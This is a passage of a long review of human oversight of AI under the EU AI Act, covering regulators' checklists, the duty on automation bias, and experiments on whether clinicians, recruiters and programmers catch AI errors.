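ISO/IEC 42105 is also in development. DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) lists it as a draft international standard with an enquiry period until 16 February 2026. The standard is guidance, and would create no presumption of conformity under the AI Act unless the European standards bodies adopted it and it was cited in the Official Journal.

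### What regulators ask for

Until the standards are finished, organisations have only non-binding guidance from regulators. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has published the most detailed list.

The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) examines a dozen assumptions that the EDPS considers wrong, for example that overseers have the authority to decide. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, each with a different level of support. Advisers had the formal power to override it, but they had too much work and too little guidance on when to step in, and some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides. An inspector who read only the advisers' formal powers would not have found these problems.

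In May 2026, the EDPS turned this analysis into its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, about forty items that institutions can use to assess themselves. Several items address the Polish problem directly: a maximum workload per shift, a task description that explicitly mentions overrides, and the authority to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. Others cover training on automation bias, a second reviewer for high-stakes decisions, and planted anomalies to keep overseers alert. The EDPS warns that the list is not a formal compliance tool. It also states that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not be in use until someone has fixed it.

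The Spanish agency for supervising AI, AESIA (2025), proposes measures for each paragraph of Article 14. Its most interesting proposal is a "forced error" mode. The provider builds in a function that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer switches it on before launch and during training to see whether people notice. In AESIA's example, an insulin pump system proposes an unsuitable dose from abnormal blood values. The doctor has to spot the problem, mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one, so the test also covers whether her correction is right. AESIA restricts the mode to test environments, since a deliberate error in live use could hurt someone.

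The guide ends with a list of 32 documents that could help to prove compliance. Twenty-four are requirement documents or manuals about the Act's other duties, from data governance to cybersecurity. Only one concerns the forced-error mode, and it is a manual that describes the function. The list does not include a record of how many forced errors the doctors caught.

AESIA also wants the deployer to document the system's level of autonomy. For high-risk uses, it usually recommends that a person validate each action and advises against letting the system act first and having a person reverse the action later. That is sensible where harm is hard to undo. But even if a document states that a person validates every action, that person may still be approving actions routinely, as Baum and Laux warned.

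Guidance from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, addresses a different legal question. It helps organisations judge whether human involvement is meaningful enough that a decision isn't "solely" automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. The consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), drew on research, court decisions and the authority's own experience. Several respondents wanted to know what legal status the guidance would have, according to the authority's summary of their replies, *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025).

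The Dutch Data Protection Authority published the final version of its guidance on meaningful human intervention on 23 July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) describes a four-part framework in which the person assessing a case must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm didn't use. The authority has since cited the guidance in a letter to the Dutch tax administration about automated risk selection (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken*), so non-binding guidance can still matter to an organisation under supervision.

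Documents that satisfy the AI Act may not be enough under the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier cite the 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment on credit scores. The EU's Court of Justice looked at whether the final decision depended decisively on the automated score, even if a bank employee could decide otherwise. On their reading, a bank could meet its oversight duties under the AI Act, warn its staff about automation bias, and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

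### Presence, ability and performance

The items in these documents differ in how directly they relate to reducing harm. Some check presence (whether a feature, rule or course exists). Others check ability (whether a person can do something, such as explain the tool's limits). A few check performance (what people do when the system is wrong or right). The table sorts a sample of items, including an illustrative one from Langer, Lazar and Baum's *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025).

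| Item | Source | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| There is a stop button | Langer and colleagues | Presence |
| The task description mentions overrides | EDPS | Presence |
| A manual describes the forced-error mode | AESIA | Presence |
| An evaluation confirms that trainees have absorbed the material | AESIA | Ability |
| Staff periodically make decisions without the system | EDPS | Ability |
| The deployer analyses how people respond to forced errors | AESIA | Performance, in a test environment |
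| The organisation records how accurately and quickly overseers respond to planted anomalies | EDPS | Performance |
| The organisation measures how oversight affects the quality of decisions | EDPS | Performance |

Most checklist items are presence items, which is understandable because an auditor can verify them in an afternoon. But even the performance items are much weaker evidence when they appear on a checklist. The EDPS wants institutions to define indicators such as the error detection rate and the frequency of overrides, and to report them to management. An institution whose overseers catch 5% of errors can satisfy this item as truthfully as one whose overseers catch 80%, because the item requires only that a measurement exist. The two example indicators also leave out the false override rate.

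Some items that check whether a measure is present also rest on the assumption that it helps. For example, the checklist includes plain-language summaries of the system's reasoning. Yet the EDPS itself had cited an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when given wrong recommendations with easily understood explanations. A hospital could therefore make its oversight worse by adding the explanations needed to meet this item.

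A checklist is much better at exposing bad oversight than at confirming good oversight. If there is no stop button, or the overseer needs permission to use it, no experiment is needed to show that oversight is inadequate. Suppose that half of all hospitals oversee their tools well, that 95% of these pass a checklist, and that 80% of the others also pass, because courses and manuals are easy to produce. A hospital that fails then has only a 20% chance of being one of the good ones, while a hospital that passes has a 54% chance, barely above the 50% it had before the check. These percentages are invented and the real ones are unknown, but an inspector will learn little from a pass whenever badly overseen systems pass almost as often as well overseen ones.

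### From checklist to experiment

Langer and colleagues expect compliance testing to develop somewhere between checklists and experiments. With a checklist, an auditor works through items translated from Article 14. In an experiment, researchers have overseers monitor the system for a set period and assess whether they detect wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. Researchers could also compare designs, such as several ways of explaining an output, to find the one that best supports oversight.

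Checklists are attractive because they cost little, but an organisation may count as compliant without anyone ensuring that its oversight works. They are also harder to write than they look. Article 14 yields a handful of items, but a checklist could also specify the skills an overseer needs or the maximum length of a shift, and there is no obvious place to stop. Langer and colleagues add that it is unclear how often an organisation should repeat the check, or whether signs of trouble should trigger a new one.

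Experiments measure effectiveness directly, but they require expertise in psychology or human-computer interaction, and one study is often not enough for a reliable conclusion. Results from one oversight task also may not apply to another. Someone who watches an autonomous vehicle needs to stay vigilant for hours, while someone who reviews credit decisions may need training in ethical reasoning. Even within one hospital, a software update or a change of staff could make earlier results obsolete.

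Both approaches are difficult partly because people disagree about what counts as a fair output, and because understanding or awareness is hard to measure. Langer and colleagues worry that vague standards may lead small companies to give up on AI because they can't tell whether they comply, and may let other companies defend almost any arrangement after the fact as the best one possible.

Their "obvious solution" is to combine the two approaches, for instance by adding an empirical test when a checklist doesn't give sufficiently clear results. They offer this only as an example and say that finding a workable combination is a task for the near future. The idea is still worth trying on one of their own items: "The human oversight person has been made aware of their tendency to overtrust outputs."

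In the hospital discussed earlier, radiologists have forty seconds per scan. They have all attended the course on automation bias and signed the attendance sheet, so the answer to the checklist item is clearly yes. The proposed rule requires an experiment only when the paperwork is unclear, so it would not require one here. This hospital still needs one, because its paperwork shows that the radiologists attended a course, not that they can catch the system's errors in forty seconds.

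It would be better to choose how to check each item based on how far it is from the harm it should prevent and how serious that harm is. An auditor can test a stop button by pressing it and seeing whether the system halts safely, which costs almost nothing. For automation bias, the attendance sheet shows that the hospital warned its radiologists, and a quiz could show that they remember the warning. But somebody has to look at the radiologists' decisions to find out whether they still over-rely on the tool.

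Such a test needs a comparison with unaided work. Suppose the radiologists find 40 of 50 bleeds when they read scans alone, but only 30 of 50 similar bleeds when the tool shows "no bleed". They miss 20 bleeds with the tool but would probably have missed about 10 of those anyway, so the best estimate of the tool's harmful influence is 20 percentage points. With 50 independent scans in each group, the margin of error is about plus or minus 18 points, so even a difference this large would only just rule out chance.

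It also takes some effort to obtain. If the tool is wrong on 4% of scans, a hospital needs about 1,250 scans to collect 50 errors. A provider could reduce that effort by assembling the scans once for all its customers, much as AESIA envisages with the forced-error mode. Each hospital would still have to run the test with its own staff at its usual working pace, because a result from radiologists who had five minutes per scan is weak evidence of how colleagues with forty seconds would perform.

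### What the duty of awareness demands

Whether a regulator could insist on such a test depends on what Article 14(4)(b) requires. Laux and Ruschemeier believe it is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, so there is no earlier practice to go by. The bias it names, automation bias, is the only psychological bias in the Act, although people are subject to others, including algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate.

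Laux and Ruschemeier want the provision to require measures that lower the likelihood of automation bias. Providers may well read it as a duty to notify, and put a paragraph about over-reliance in the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this reading, arguing that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective and that this requirement would mean nothing if nobody checked whether the warnings had made a difference.

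This goes further than the Act's wording, which mentions only enabling people to "remain aware". Even if a warning nobody reads isn't enough, the duty could still end once the overseer is aware. Laux and Ruschemeier concede that many useful measures, such as a lighter workload, reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it. On a narrow reading, these measures would fall outside the duty, which is one reason Laux and Ruschemeier consider the Act's focus on awareness a mistake.

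Another problem is that the Act places the duty on the provider, while many causes of automation bias are outside the provider's control. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the hospital controls workload, the working environment and most of the training, and nobody fully controls tiredness. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that deployers share the duty, because Article 26(2) requires deployers to give overseers the necessary competence, training and support. They consider this interpretation plausible but not certain.

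Laux and Ruschemeier also see a risk of overcorrection. A provider that fears a fine for automation bias has a reason to design the system so that people reject its outputs too often. The hospital and its patients, rather than the provider, would bear the consequences of these false overrides. Article 14(4) doesn't mention this opposite error. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the omission may reflect a preference for human autonomy, even if it leads to some human mistakes.

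### Proving that automation bias occurred

Suppose a patient dies after a radiologist approves an AI tool's wrong "no bleed" reading, and the family blames automation bias. A single decision can hardly prove this, because the radiologist may have trusted the tool too much, or she may have examined the scan carefully and missed a bleed that most of her colleagues would also have missed. Laux and Ruschemeier note that psychologists usually need many decisions to establish a bias, and that re-enacting the work as an experiment would probably be too slow and expensive.

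A standardised test of a person's susceptibility to automation bias might one day be cheaper. But psychologists still dispute how well the closest existing model, the Implicit Association Test for unconscious prejudice, predicts behaviour. Automation bias also appears to be mainly a matter of attention, which a test of associations wouldn't capture. Another obstacle is that in some fields, such as hiring, people may not agree on what the right decision was.

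Laux and Ruschemeier treat the occurrence of automation bias as possible evidence that the provider or deployer failed in its duty. That inference works on their broad reading, under which the duty is to reduce the bias. It is much weaker if the duty is only to make people aware of the bias, because even solid proof that the radiologist was biased wouldn't show that the radiologist was unaware of it.

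For now, they consider expert testimony the only viable method. A psychologist would review the radiologist's working conditions, including what she had learned about automation bias, and check the time stamps of her decisions for signs of inattention. Documents are more useful in this kind of review than in a checklist because the expert can look for a pattern across thousands of cases. AESIA recommends that systems record both their proposed output and the person's final action, which would supply much of the material.

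The expert would still have to interpret the log with care. An approval after four seconds looks bad if the output was wrong, but it may be reasonable for an obviously normal scan. The log records outputs, decisions and times but not the correct diagnosis, so someone would have to check later scans or patient records to find out which quick approvals were mistakes.

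## Laboratory experiments on whether people catch AI errors

Researchers can measure both the detection rate and the false override rate in a laboratory experiment because, unlike with a hospital's log, they choose cases whose correct answers they already know.

### How the experiments work

Researchers first collect cases, such as scans, patient histories or short programming tasks, and settle on a reference answer for each. For a knee scan, this may be what the surgeon found when operating. They then get an AI output for every case, either by running a real system or by writing the outputs themselves and telling participants that an AI produced them. Some outputs are wrong, by accident or by design. Participants decide each case with the output in front of them, and the researchers compare the decisions with the reference answers.

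A complete experiment scores the AI alone, the person alone and the two together. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned physicians to use either conventional resources only or those resources plus a language model, and tested the model alone. The model alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it. Many experiments don't test the AI alone, so a hospital can learn from them whether a tool helps its doctors, but not whether the tool would do better without them.

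Other experiments compare people who get wrong advice with people who get correct advice, which can exaggerate the harm of wrong advice. Suppose doctors diagnose 70% of cases correctly on their own, 85% with correct advice and 60% with wrong advice. The two advised groups differ by 25 percentage points, but wrong advice lowered accuracy by only 10. The other 15 points are the benefit of correct advice, and separating the two effects requires a group that gets no advice.

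### Better than the person, worse than the AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured how well people did alone, AI did alone, and people did with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of the scores), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as our radiologist does.

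When people alone outperformed the AI, people and AI together did better than either alone, by 0.46 standard deviations on average. When the AI alone outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54 standard deviations.

One study in the sample used the same interface for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting every output. They classified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it.

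Arithmetic would produce much of this pattern even if judgment about trust didn't differ. In a hypothetical yes-or-no task, the AI is right 95% of the time and the person 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree on 23 of every 100 cases, and the AI is right in 19 of those. If the person overrules the AI every time they disagree, accuracy falls to 80%. If she overrules it in a random half of the disagreements, accuracy is 87.5%, better than hers alone but worse than the AI's. To beat the AI, she has to tell the 4 disagreements in which she is right from the 19 in which she is wrong.

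Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey (2025) address this situation, in which a highly reliable system leads to suboptimal joint performance. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article for general readers, attributes the problem to how people interact with reliable systems, not to faulty AI. Older experiments with alarm systems suggest a likely reason. People who notice that an alarm sometimes errs tend to comply with it less and rely on their own judgment, even where the alarm is better than they are. If so, the loss comes from false overrides rather than automation bias. Overconfidence may contribute to these overrides.

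In-Mind also predicts that the gap between what AI could achieve and what people achieve with it will widen as AI improves. In the example, if the AI were right 99% of the time and the person behaved as before, the combination would be right 89.5% of the time, and the gap would grow from 7.5 points to 9.5. But people could learn to overrule a better system less often.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) provides some evidence on newer systems. It used AI agents to search for experiments with generative AI, extract the results and pool them. By October 2026, the agents had covered 420 papers, nearly all of which were not in the first review. People with AI again outperformed people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations.

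This confirms the 2024 finding for a different kind of AI, but it doesn't show that the shortfall has grown. The two estimates' margins of error overlap, and the second estimate rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons because few experiments tested the AI alone. The pipeline may also have misread some papers. Its creators checked 30 at each stage themselves, which they describe as a sanity check.

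Neither average settles whether human oversight works. Both reviews pool accuracy, speed, quality and other measures of performance, so a human-AI combination that makes more mistakes but fewer dangerous ones can count as a loss. Results also varied greatly between experiments. And the better of the human or the AI alone is a demanding baseline, because a hospital may not know in advance whether its radiologists or its AI tool will do better on its own patients.

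### Clinicians who get wrong advice

A combined score doesn't show how many of the AI's errors people caught. To measure that, we need experiments that report how people did on the cases the AI got wrong.

*Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals diagnosed ruptures of the anterior cruciate ligament from knee scans. Each clinician read the same 200 scans twice, once with a real AI tool and once without it, at least two weeks apart and in random order. Beforehand, they all saw examples of the tool's mistakes and were told not to rely on it completely. Their average accuracy was 87.2% without the tool and 96.4% with it.

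We can calculate the rates from earlier using the published breakdown of the 8,000 AI-assisted readings. The tool was wrong in about 9% of the readings. Clinicians gave the right diagnosis in 67% of those, and they departed from a correct output less than 1% of the time. They were therefore about 100 times as likely to reject a wrong output as a correct one. If accepting a wrong output did as much harm as rejecting a correct one, a ratio of 10 would have been enough to break even. Clinicians using the tool were also right more often than the tool alone, which was right about 91% of the time.

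On average, the clinicians were slightly less accurate than the tool, so the 2024 review would lead us to expect a loss. The difference may be explained by the display, which showed how often the tool had been right at that level of confidence, and by the clinicians' access to the patient's history as well as the scan.

Wang and colleagues emphasize that in 132 readings, a clinician who had been right without the tool accepted its wrong answer. These readings made up 45.5% of the remaining mistakes, a share that is high partly because the tool had eliminated so many others.

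Some of the 132 were probably due to chance as well. On the scans that the tool got wrong, clinicians also changed from a wrong answer to the right one in about 60 readings, which the tool's advice can't explain. The drop in their accuracy on these scans, from 77% without the tool to 67% with it, is a better estimate of the damage. None of the clinicians interviewed afterwards believed that the tool had misled them.

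The damage was concentrated in cases where the tool put the probability of a rupture between about 5% and 53%. In those cases, the clinicians did worse with the tool than without it. Wang and colleagues proposed hiding the tool's answer in such cases and estimated from the existing data that this would cut the misleading events by 41.7%. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence collaborative performance* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) has since explored the same remedy for predictions that may be less accurate for certain groups of patients.

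Radiologists did far worse in a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to standard categories of suspicion with help from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had written its suggestions themselves. They made the first 10 correct to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

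When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists chose the right category only 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%. When the suggestion was correct, all three groups chose the right category about 80% of the time. The lower figures are a lower bound on how often the radiologists noticed a problem, because someone who rejects a wrong category can still choose another wrong one. Part of the fall from 80% also comes from losing good advice rather than from receiving bad advice.

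Language models give advice in fluent prose, which might make errors harder to doubt. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, all 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group's suggestions contained no errors. The researchers planted clinically significant errors in the other group's suggestions, in three of the six cases according to the newsletter AI-Rx.

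About 70% of the physicians consulted the model, and those in the group with planted errors scored significantly lower, so the course did not fully protect them from the errors. It is less clear whether the trial measured automation bias. In the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, Akhtar (2025) interprets a larger gap between the groups as stronger bias, but that gap reflects both the harm of bad advice and the benefit of good advice.

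HealthDay (2023) reports on an earlier trial in which Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, two of them without any AI, and asked for the likely cause. Clinicians were more accurate with a standard AI model than without AI, and less accurate with a systematically biased model than without AI.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) repeated the Pakistani study's design with 72 physicians trained in AI and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. All the physicians saw the flawed advice, but half also saw ratings of how accurate each recommendation was likely to be. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, so at least some of the harm from bad advice seems avoidable.

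### Errors that leave no trace

In the studies described so far, overseers had some way of spotting the error, because the ligament or tumour was visible on the scan to someone who looked carefully. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports an experiment in which overseers had much less chance of spotting the error.

The 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted how American high school students had ranked in a national maths test. For each of 20 students, they saw nine facts, such as favourite subject and family background, and an estimate from either a statistical model or another person. One group of 108 had to submit the estimate unchanged, while the other 184 participants could adjust it first. Everyone could earn up to 15 Swiss francs for an accurate prediction, but nobody learned during the experiment how well they were doing.

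Participants who could adjust the estimates did so 63% of the time, but their predictions were off by 18.0 percentile points on average, compared with 17.4 for the unchanged estimates. They adjusted 60% of the estimates that were off by 26 points or more and 64% of the others. When they adjusted a badly wrong estimate, they also moved it less, by 9.6 points compared with 11.3 for the others.

Sele and Chugunova conclude that the monitors failed as an "emergency brake". They did fail, but the task gave them little chance to succeed. Participants had the same nine facts about each student as the model, and could not tell from them when a student with an unremarkable profile had done brilliantly in the test. They therefore lacked epistemic access, one of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions. The drop in accuracy was also small, at 0.6 points.

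The experiment is therefore a good model of an overseer who has only the information the AI has, such as a bank employee who reviews a credit score using the same data, but a poor model of one with additional information. In a study of child welfare hotlines by De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), cited in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026), workers were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong.

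Overseers can also miss errors that they have every means of finding. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise an AI agent that wrote short Python programs. (Software development isn't a high-risk use under the AI Act, but code can be checked objectively.) Each participant had six tasks: two where the agent's code was correct, two where it contained an error that made an automatic check fail, and two where it contained a "silent" defect that passed the check. Participants were told in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions.

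When the check failed, participants readily saw that something was wrong, but they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the program met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

The researchers reconstructed where the checking went wrong. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants went beyond the required check, such as by running an example or asking the agent to review its work. But only 35 times did they produce evidence through a targeted test that could expose the defect. They misread that evidence in five of those cases, and in four more they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

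One program, for instance, was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again didn't reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have revealed it, because the program would have shown a balance equal to the charge instead of zero. The participants had the time and tools to do this, so most of them just didn't know what to test.

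Dissanayake and colleagues also asked participants how thoroughly they had checked. Participants were more likely to have caught the defect when they felt they had been more thorough than usual, but comparing ratings between participants revealed little about who had caught it. Time spent was more informative. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though finding a defect also creates extra work. An organisation that asks overseers to certify their confidence in each decision will get high ratings whether or not they caught the defects.

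The 39% average is specific to these defects. Participants fixed the refund error 75% of the time but another defect only 8% of the time. A different selection of tasks could have produced almost any average between those rates, which is a reason to distrust any single figure for how well people catch AI errors.

### Expertise, and who decides first

Benk and Miller concluded from a study of lay people that experts are as susceptible to an AI's recommendations as novices. Experiments with actual professionals suggest otherwise, at least as to the size of the effect. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to be right when the AI was wrong. Among the people supervising the coding agent, those who called themselves advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, those in the middle 39% and beginners 17%.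 (Only 7 people were advanced and 6 were beginners, so these percentages are rough.)

Experts are less likely to be misled by AI errors, but they are still susceptible. Wang and colleagues found that these errors misled clinicians at every level, including specialists who scored 96.5% without the tool. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, describes chest X-ray research in which even experts followed wrong advice after hearing that the system was unreliable.

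Skill at the task, rather than familiarity with AI, also seems to help people catch errors. Programming skill predicted who would catch the coding agent's defects, but experience with AI agents did not. Similarly, the Pakistani physicians were still vulnerable to AI errors after 20 hours of AI training. On this evidence, a deployer choosing someone to oversee an AI that reads scans would do better with someone good at reading scans than someone good with AI tools.

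It may also matter whether people form their own view before they see the AI's. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants judged defendants accused of various crimes, with support from a supposed AI system. Some saw its verdict before judging and others afterwards. Wrong verdicts affected participants' judgments, particularly when participants saw the verdict first.

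A person who sees the AI's output before deciding may look for reasons to agree with it. Someone who decides first can compare her answer with the AI's and look more closely where they differ. But as the arithmetic above showed, a person who disagrees with a highly reliable AI is usually wrong, so deciding first could also lead to more false overrides. In many real systems, the person can't decide first. For example, a tool that sorts scans by urgency influences the radiologist before she opens the first one.

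### Stakes, habits and error rates

Participants in laboratory experiments know that nobody is hurt when they miss an error. One person in the coding study said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check more carefully in serious cases. If this is true of people generally, laboratory experiments underestimate how many errors people catch at work. Lee and colleagues' own experiment gives some reason to think that professionals behave differently when their decisions have real consequences. Admissions officers handling 19,545 real college applications were hardly swayed by which of two algorithmic scores they saw. However, the experiment did not test whether they noticed errors, because these decisions have no agreed right answer.

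Other features of the laboratory make people more likely to catch errors. Participants know they are being studied and may suspect a trick. After the first three coding tasks, the researchers showed participants their results, and one concluded that there might be "a trap in the questions". The share of silent defects that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may have contributed. An overseer at work rarely gets such a warning. Since low stakes reduce detection and suspicion increases it, we can't simply adjust a laboratory detection rate upwards or downwards to get a realistic one.

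Experimental sessions are also short, lasting perhaps an hour or two, while a radiologist may use the same tool for years, including at the end of night shifts and with patients waiting. Such short sessions can't reproduce the trust that builds over months of correct outputs, or the loss of skill that may follow when a tool does most of a task.

Habits may form quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive, since only six people were in the second situation. If the pattern holds, it would be a bad sign for jobs in which hundreds of correct outputs separate one error from the next.

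The error rates are the least realistic part of these experiments. The knee tool made errors at its natural rate of 9%, but the AI was wrong in 30% of the later mammograms, half of the physicians' cases and two-thirds of the coding tasks. A hospital would probably stop using a system that was wrong this often. High error rates also keep participants alert, and people tend to miss more errors when they are rare. The errors may also be unrepresentative, because a researcher who writes a wrong diagnosis chooses how plausible to make it.

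Researchers have a practical reason for this. If a tool is wrong on 1% of scans, a participant would have to read about 2,000 scans to see 20 errors. The clinicians in Wang and colleagues' study took 9.4 seconds per scan with the tool, and at that pace 2,000 scans would take more than five hours of uninterrupted reading. At our hospital's pace of 40 seconds per scan, they would take 22 hours.

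## Experiments that compare ways of supporting the overseer

A detection rate from the laboratory tells a hospital little about its own radiologists, but a difference between two groups in the same experiment is more useful. If one group gets an explanation with each AI output and the other doesn't, both still face the same artificial error rate and the same low stakes, so neither can account for the difference. (A measure that helps when the AI is wrong in 30% of cases might still do nothing when it is wrong in 1%.)

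### Explanations

An explanation is supposed to help people spot a bad output by showing the bad reason behind it. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) tested this in hiring, one of the Act's high-risk uses. In three online experiments, 791 students played recruiters deciding which applicants met the criteria for a job as head of quality management at a car company. Each student judged 16 CVs, half of them from suitable applicants. Some students worked alone, some got advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time, and some got the same advice with an explanation.

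In two experiments, the explanation was a heatmap that coloured the words most important to the AI's output. In the third, it was a bar for each criterion, green if the applicant fully met it and red otherwise. The bars should have made some errors easy to spot, such as when the AI called an applicant unsuitable even though every bar was green.

| Share of correct decisions | Alone | AI advice | AI advice, explained | Advice correct (both groups) | Advice wrong (both groups) |
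|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap, 60 seconds per CV | 70.6% | 73.7% | 74.4% | 78.4% | 61.1% |
| Heatmap, no time limit | 72.7% | 72.8% | 73.6% | 76.9% | 62.1% |
| Bars | 72.0% | 72.6% | 74.3% | 76.9% | 63.0% |

Explanations made no significant difference to accuracy in any of the three experiments. When the advice was wrong, the odds of a correct decision were 26% higher with explanations in the first experiment, 25% lower in the second and 7% higher in the third. This variation looks like chance.

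The first experiment also shows how the wrong comparison group could mislead a buyer. The group with explained advice did significantly better than the group without advice, so a provider could truthfully advertise that its explainable AI improves hiring decisions. But the group with unexplained advice did almost as well, and the explanation's effect is the difference between the two groups that received advice.

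Participants in the first experiment rejected 61% of the wrong outputs and 22% of the correct ones, a ratio of 2.8. When an AI is wrong a quarter of the time and both kinds of mistake do equal harm, this ratio must exceed 3 for reviewing outputs to be better than accepting them all. Participants therefore did slightly worse than someone who accepted everything, who would have been right 75% of the time.

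With the bars, people who received wrong advice were more confident in their decisions, but no more accurate, if the advice came with an explanation. That could be a problem at work, because a confident recruiter has less reason to ask a colleague. Professional experience didn't help here either. In a separate experiment without explanations, 162 human resources workers made the right decision in 56% of the cases where the advice they received was wrong, compared with 58% for students.

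### Stated accuracy and uncertainty

Telling overseers how reliable the AI is should help them decide when to doubt it. However, only a reliability figure for each output, rather than one for the whole system, can show them which outputs need checking.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, tested the first kind. Ninety-four people looked at 192 pairs of faces and decided whether each pair showed the same person. For three quarters of the pairs they also saw a prediction from a face recognition model, labelled as 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy. The same model made all the predictions and was right on about 93% of the pairs.

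The lower figure made people more willing to disagree with the model but didn't help them tell which of its predictions to distrust. When the model was right, their odds of a correct answer were 17% lower with the 70% label than with the 95% label. When it was wrong, their odds were about 44% higher, though this estimate is rough because each person saw only three or four wrong predictions per label. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the labels.

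A figure for each output can help if it really is lower for the wrong outputs. Qazi and colleagues showed physicians ratings of this kind, which raised their scores. But Kokje and colleagues cite two earlier face-matching studies in which similarity ratings did not make people more accurate than simple "match" or "mismatch" predictions did, though one study found that the simple predictions biased people's responses more.

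Overseers may also trust a meaningless confidence score. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, asked 149 lay people to compare a photo of a robber with three faces that software had supposedly found. The researchers randomly assigned the faces confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated each face's similarity to the robber on a seven-point scale, and the average ratings were 4.2 for the face scored 98, 3.6 for the face scored 90 and 3.2 for the face scored 84. None of the three was the robber, but 110 participants picked one of them. The scores did not affect which face they picked.

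### The same accuracy with different mistakes

A label or a recommendation can change how people decide without changing how often they are right. Suppose our radiologist reads 100 scans with a bleed and 100 without. She reports 69 of the real bleeds and 16 that aren't there when she uses one display, and 84 real bleeds and 31 that aren't there when she uses another. She is right on 153 of the 200 scans both times, because with the second display she has 15 fewer misses but 15 more false alarms.

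Her sensitivity is 1.5 with either display, but her criterion has moved from 0.25 to −0.25, so she now needs less evidence to report a bleed. If a missed bleed does five times as much harm as a false alarm, the second display reduces the harm from 171 units to 111. In a police search, where naming an innocent person could be five times as bad as missing a match, the same shift would raise the harm from 111 units to 171.

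The trade-off is rarely this exact. But accuracy changes slowly when the criterion is near its best position, so a moderate shift may raise or lower accuracy too little for an experiment to detect.

Benk and Miller looked for such shifts in their word-puzzle experiment. They were interested in hypothesis-driven support, in which the system offers evidence for and against possible answers but doesn't recommend one. Without a recommendation to agree with, people should keep their own standard of evidence.

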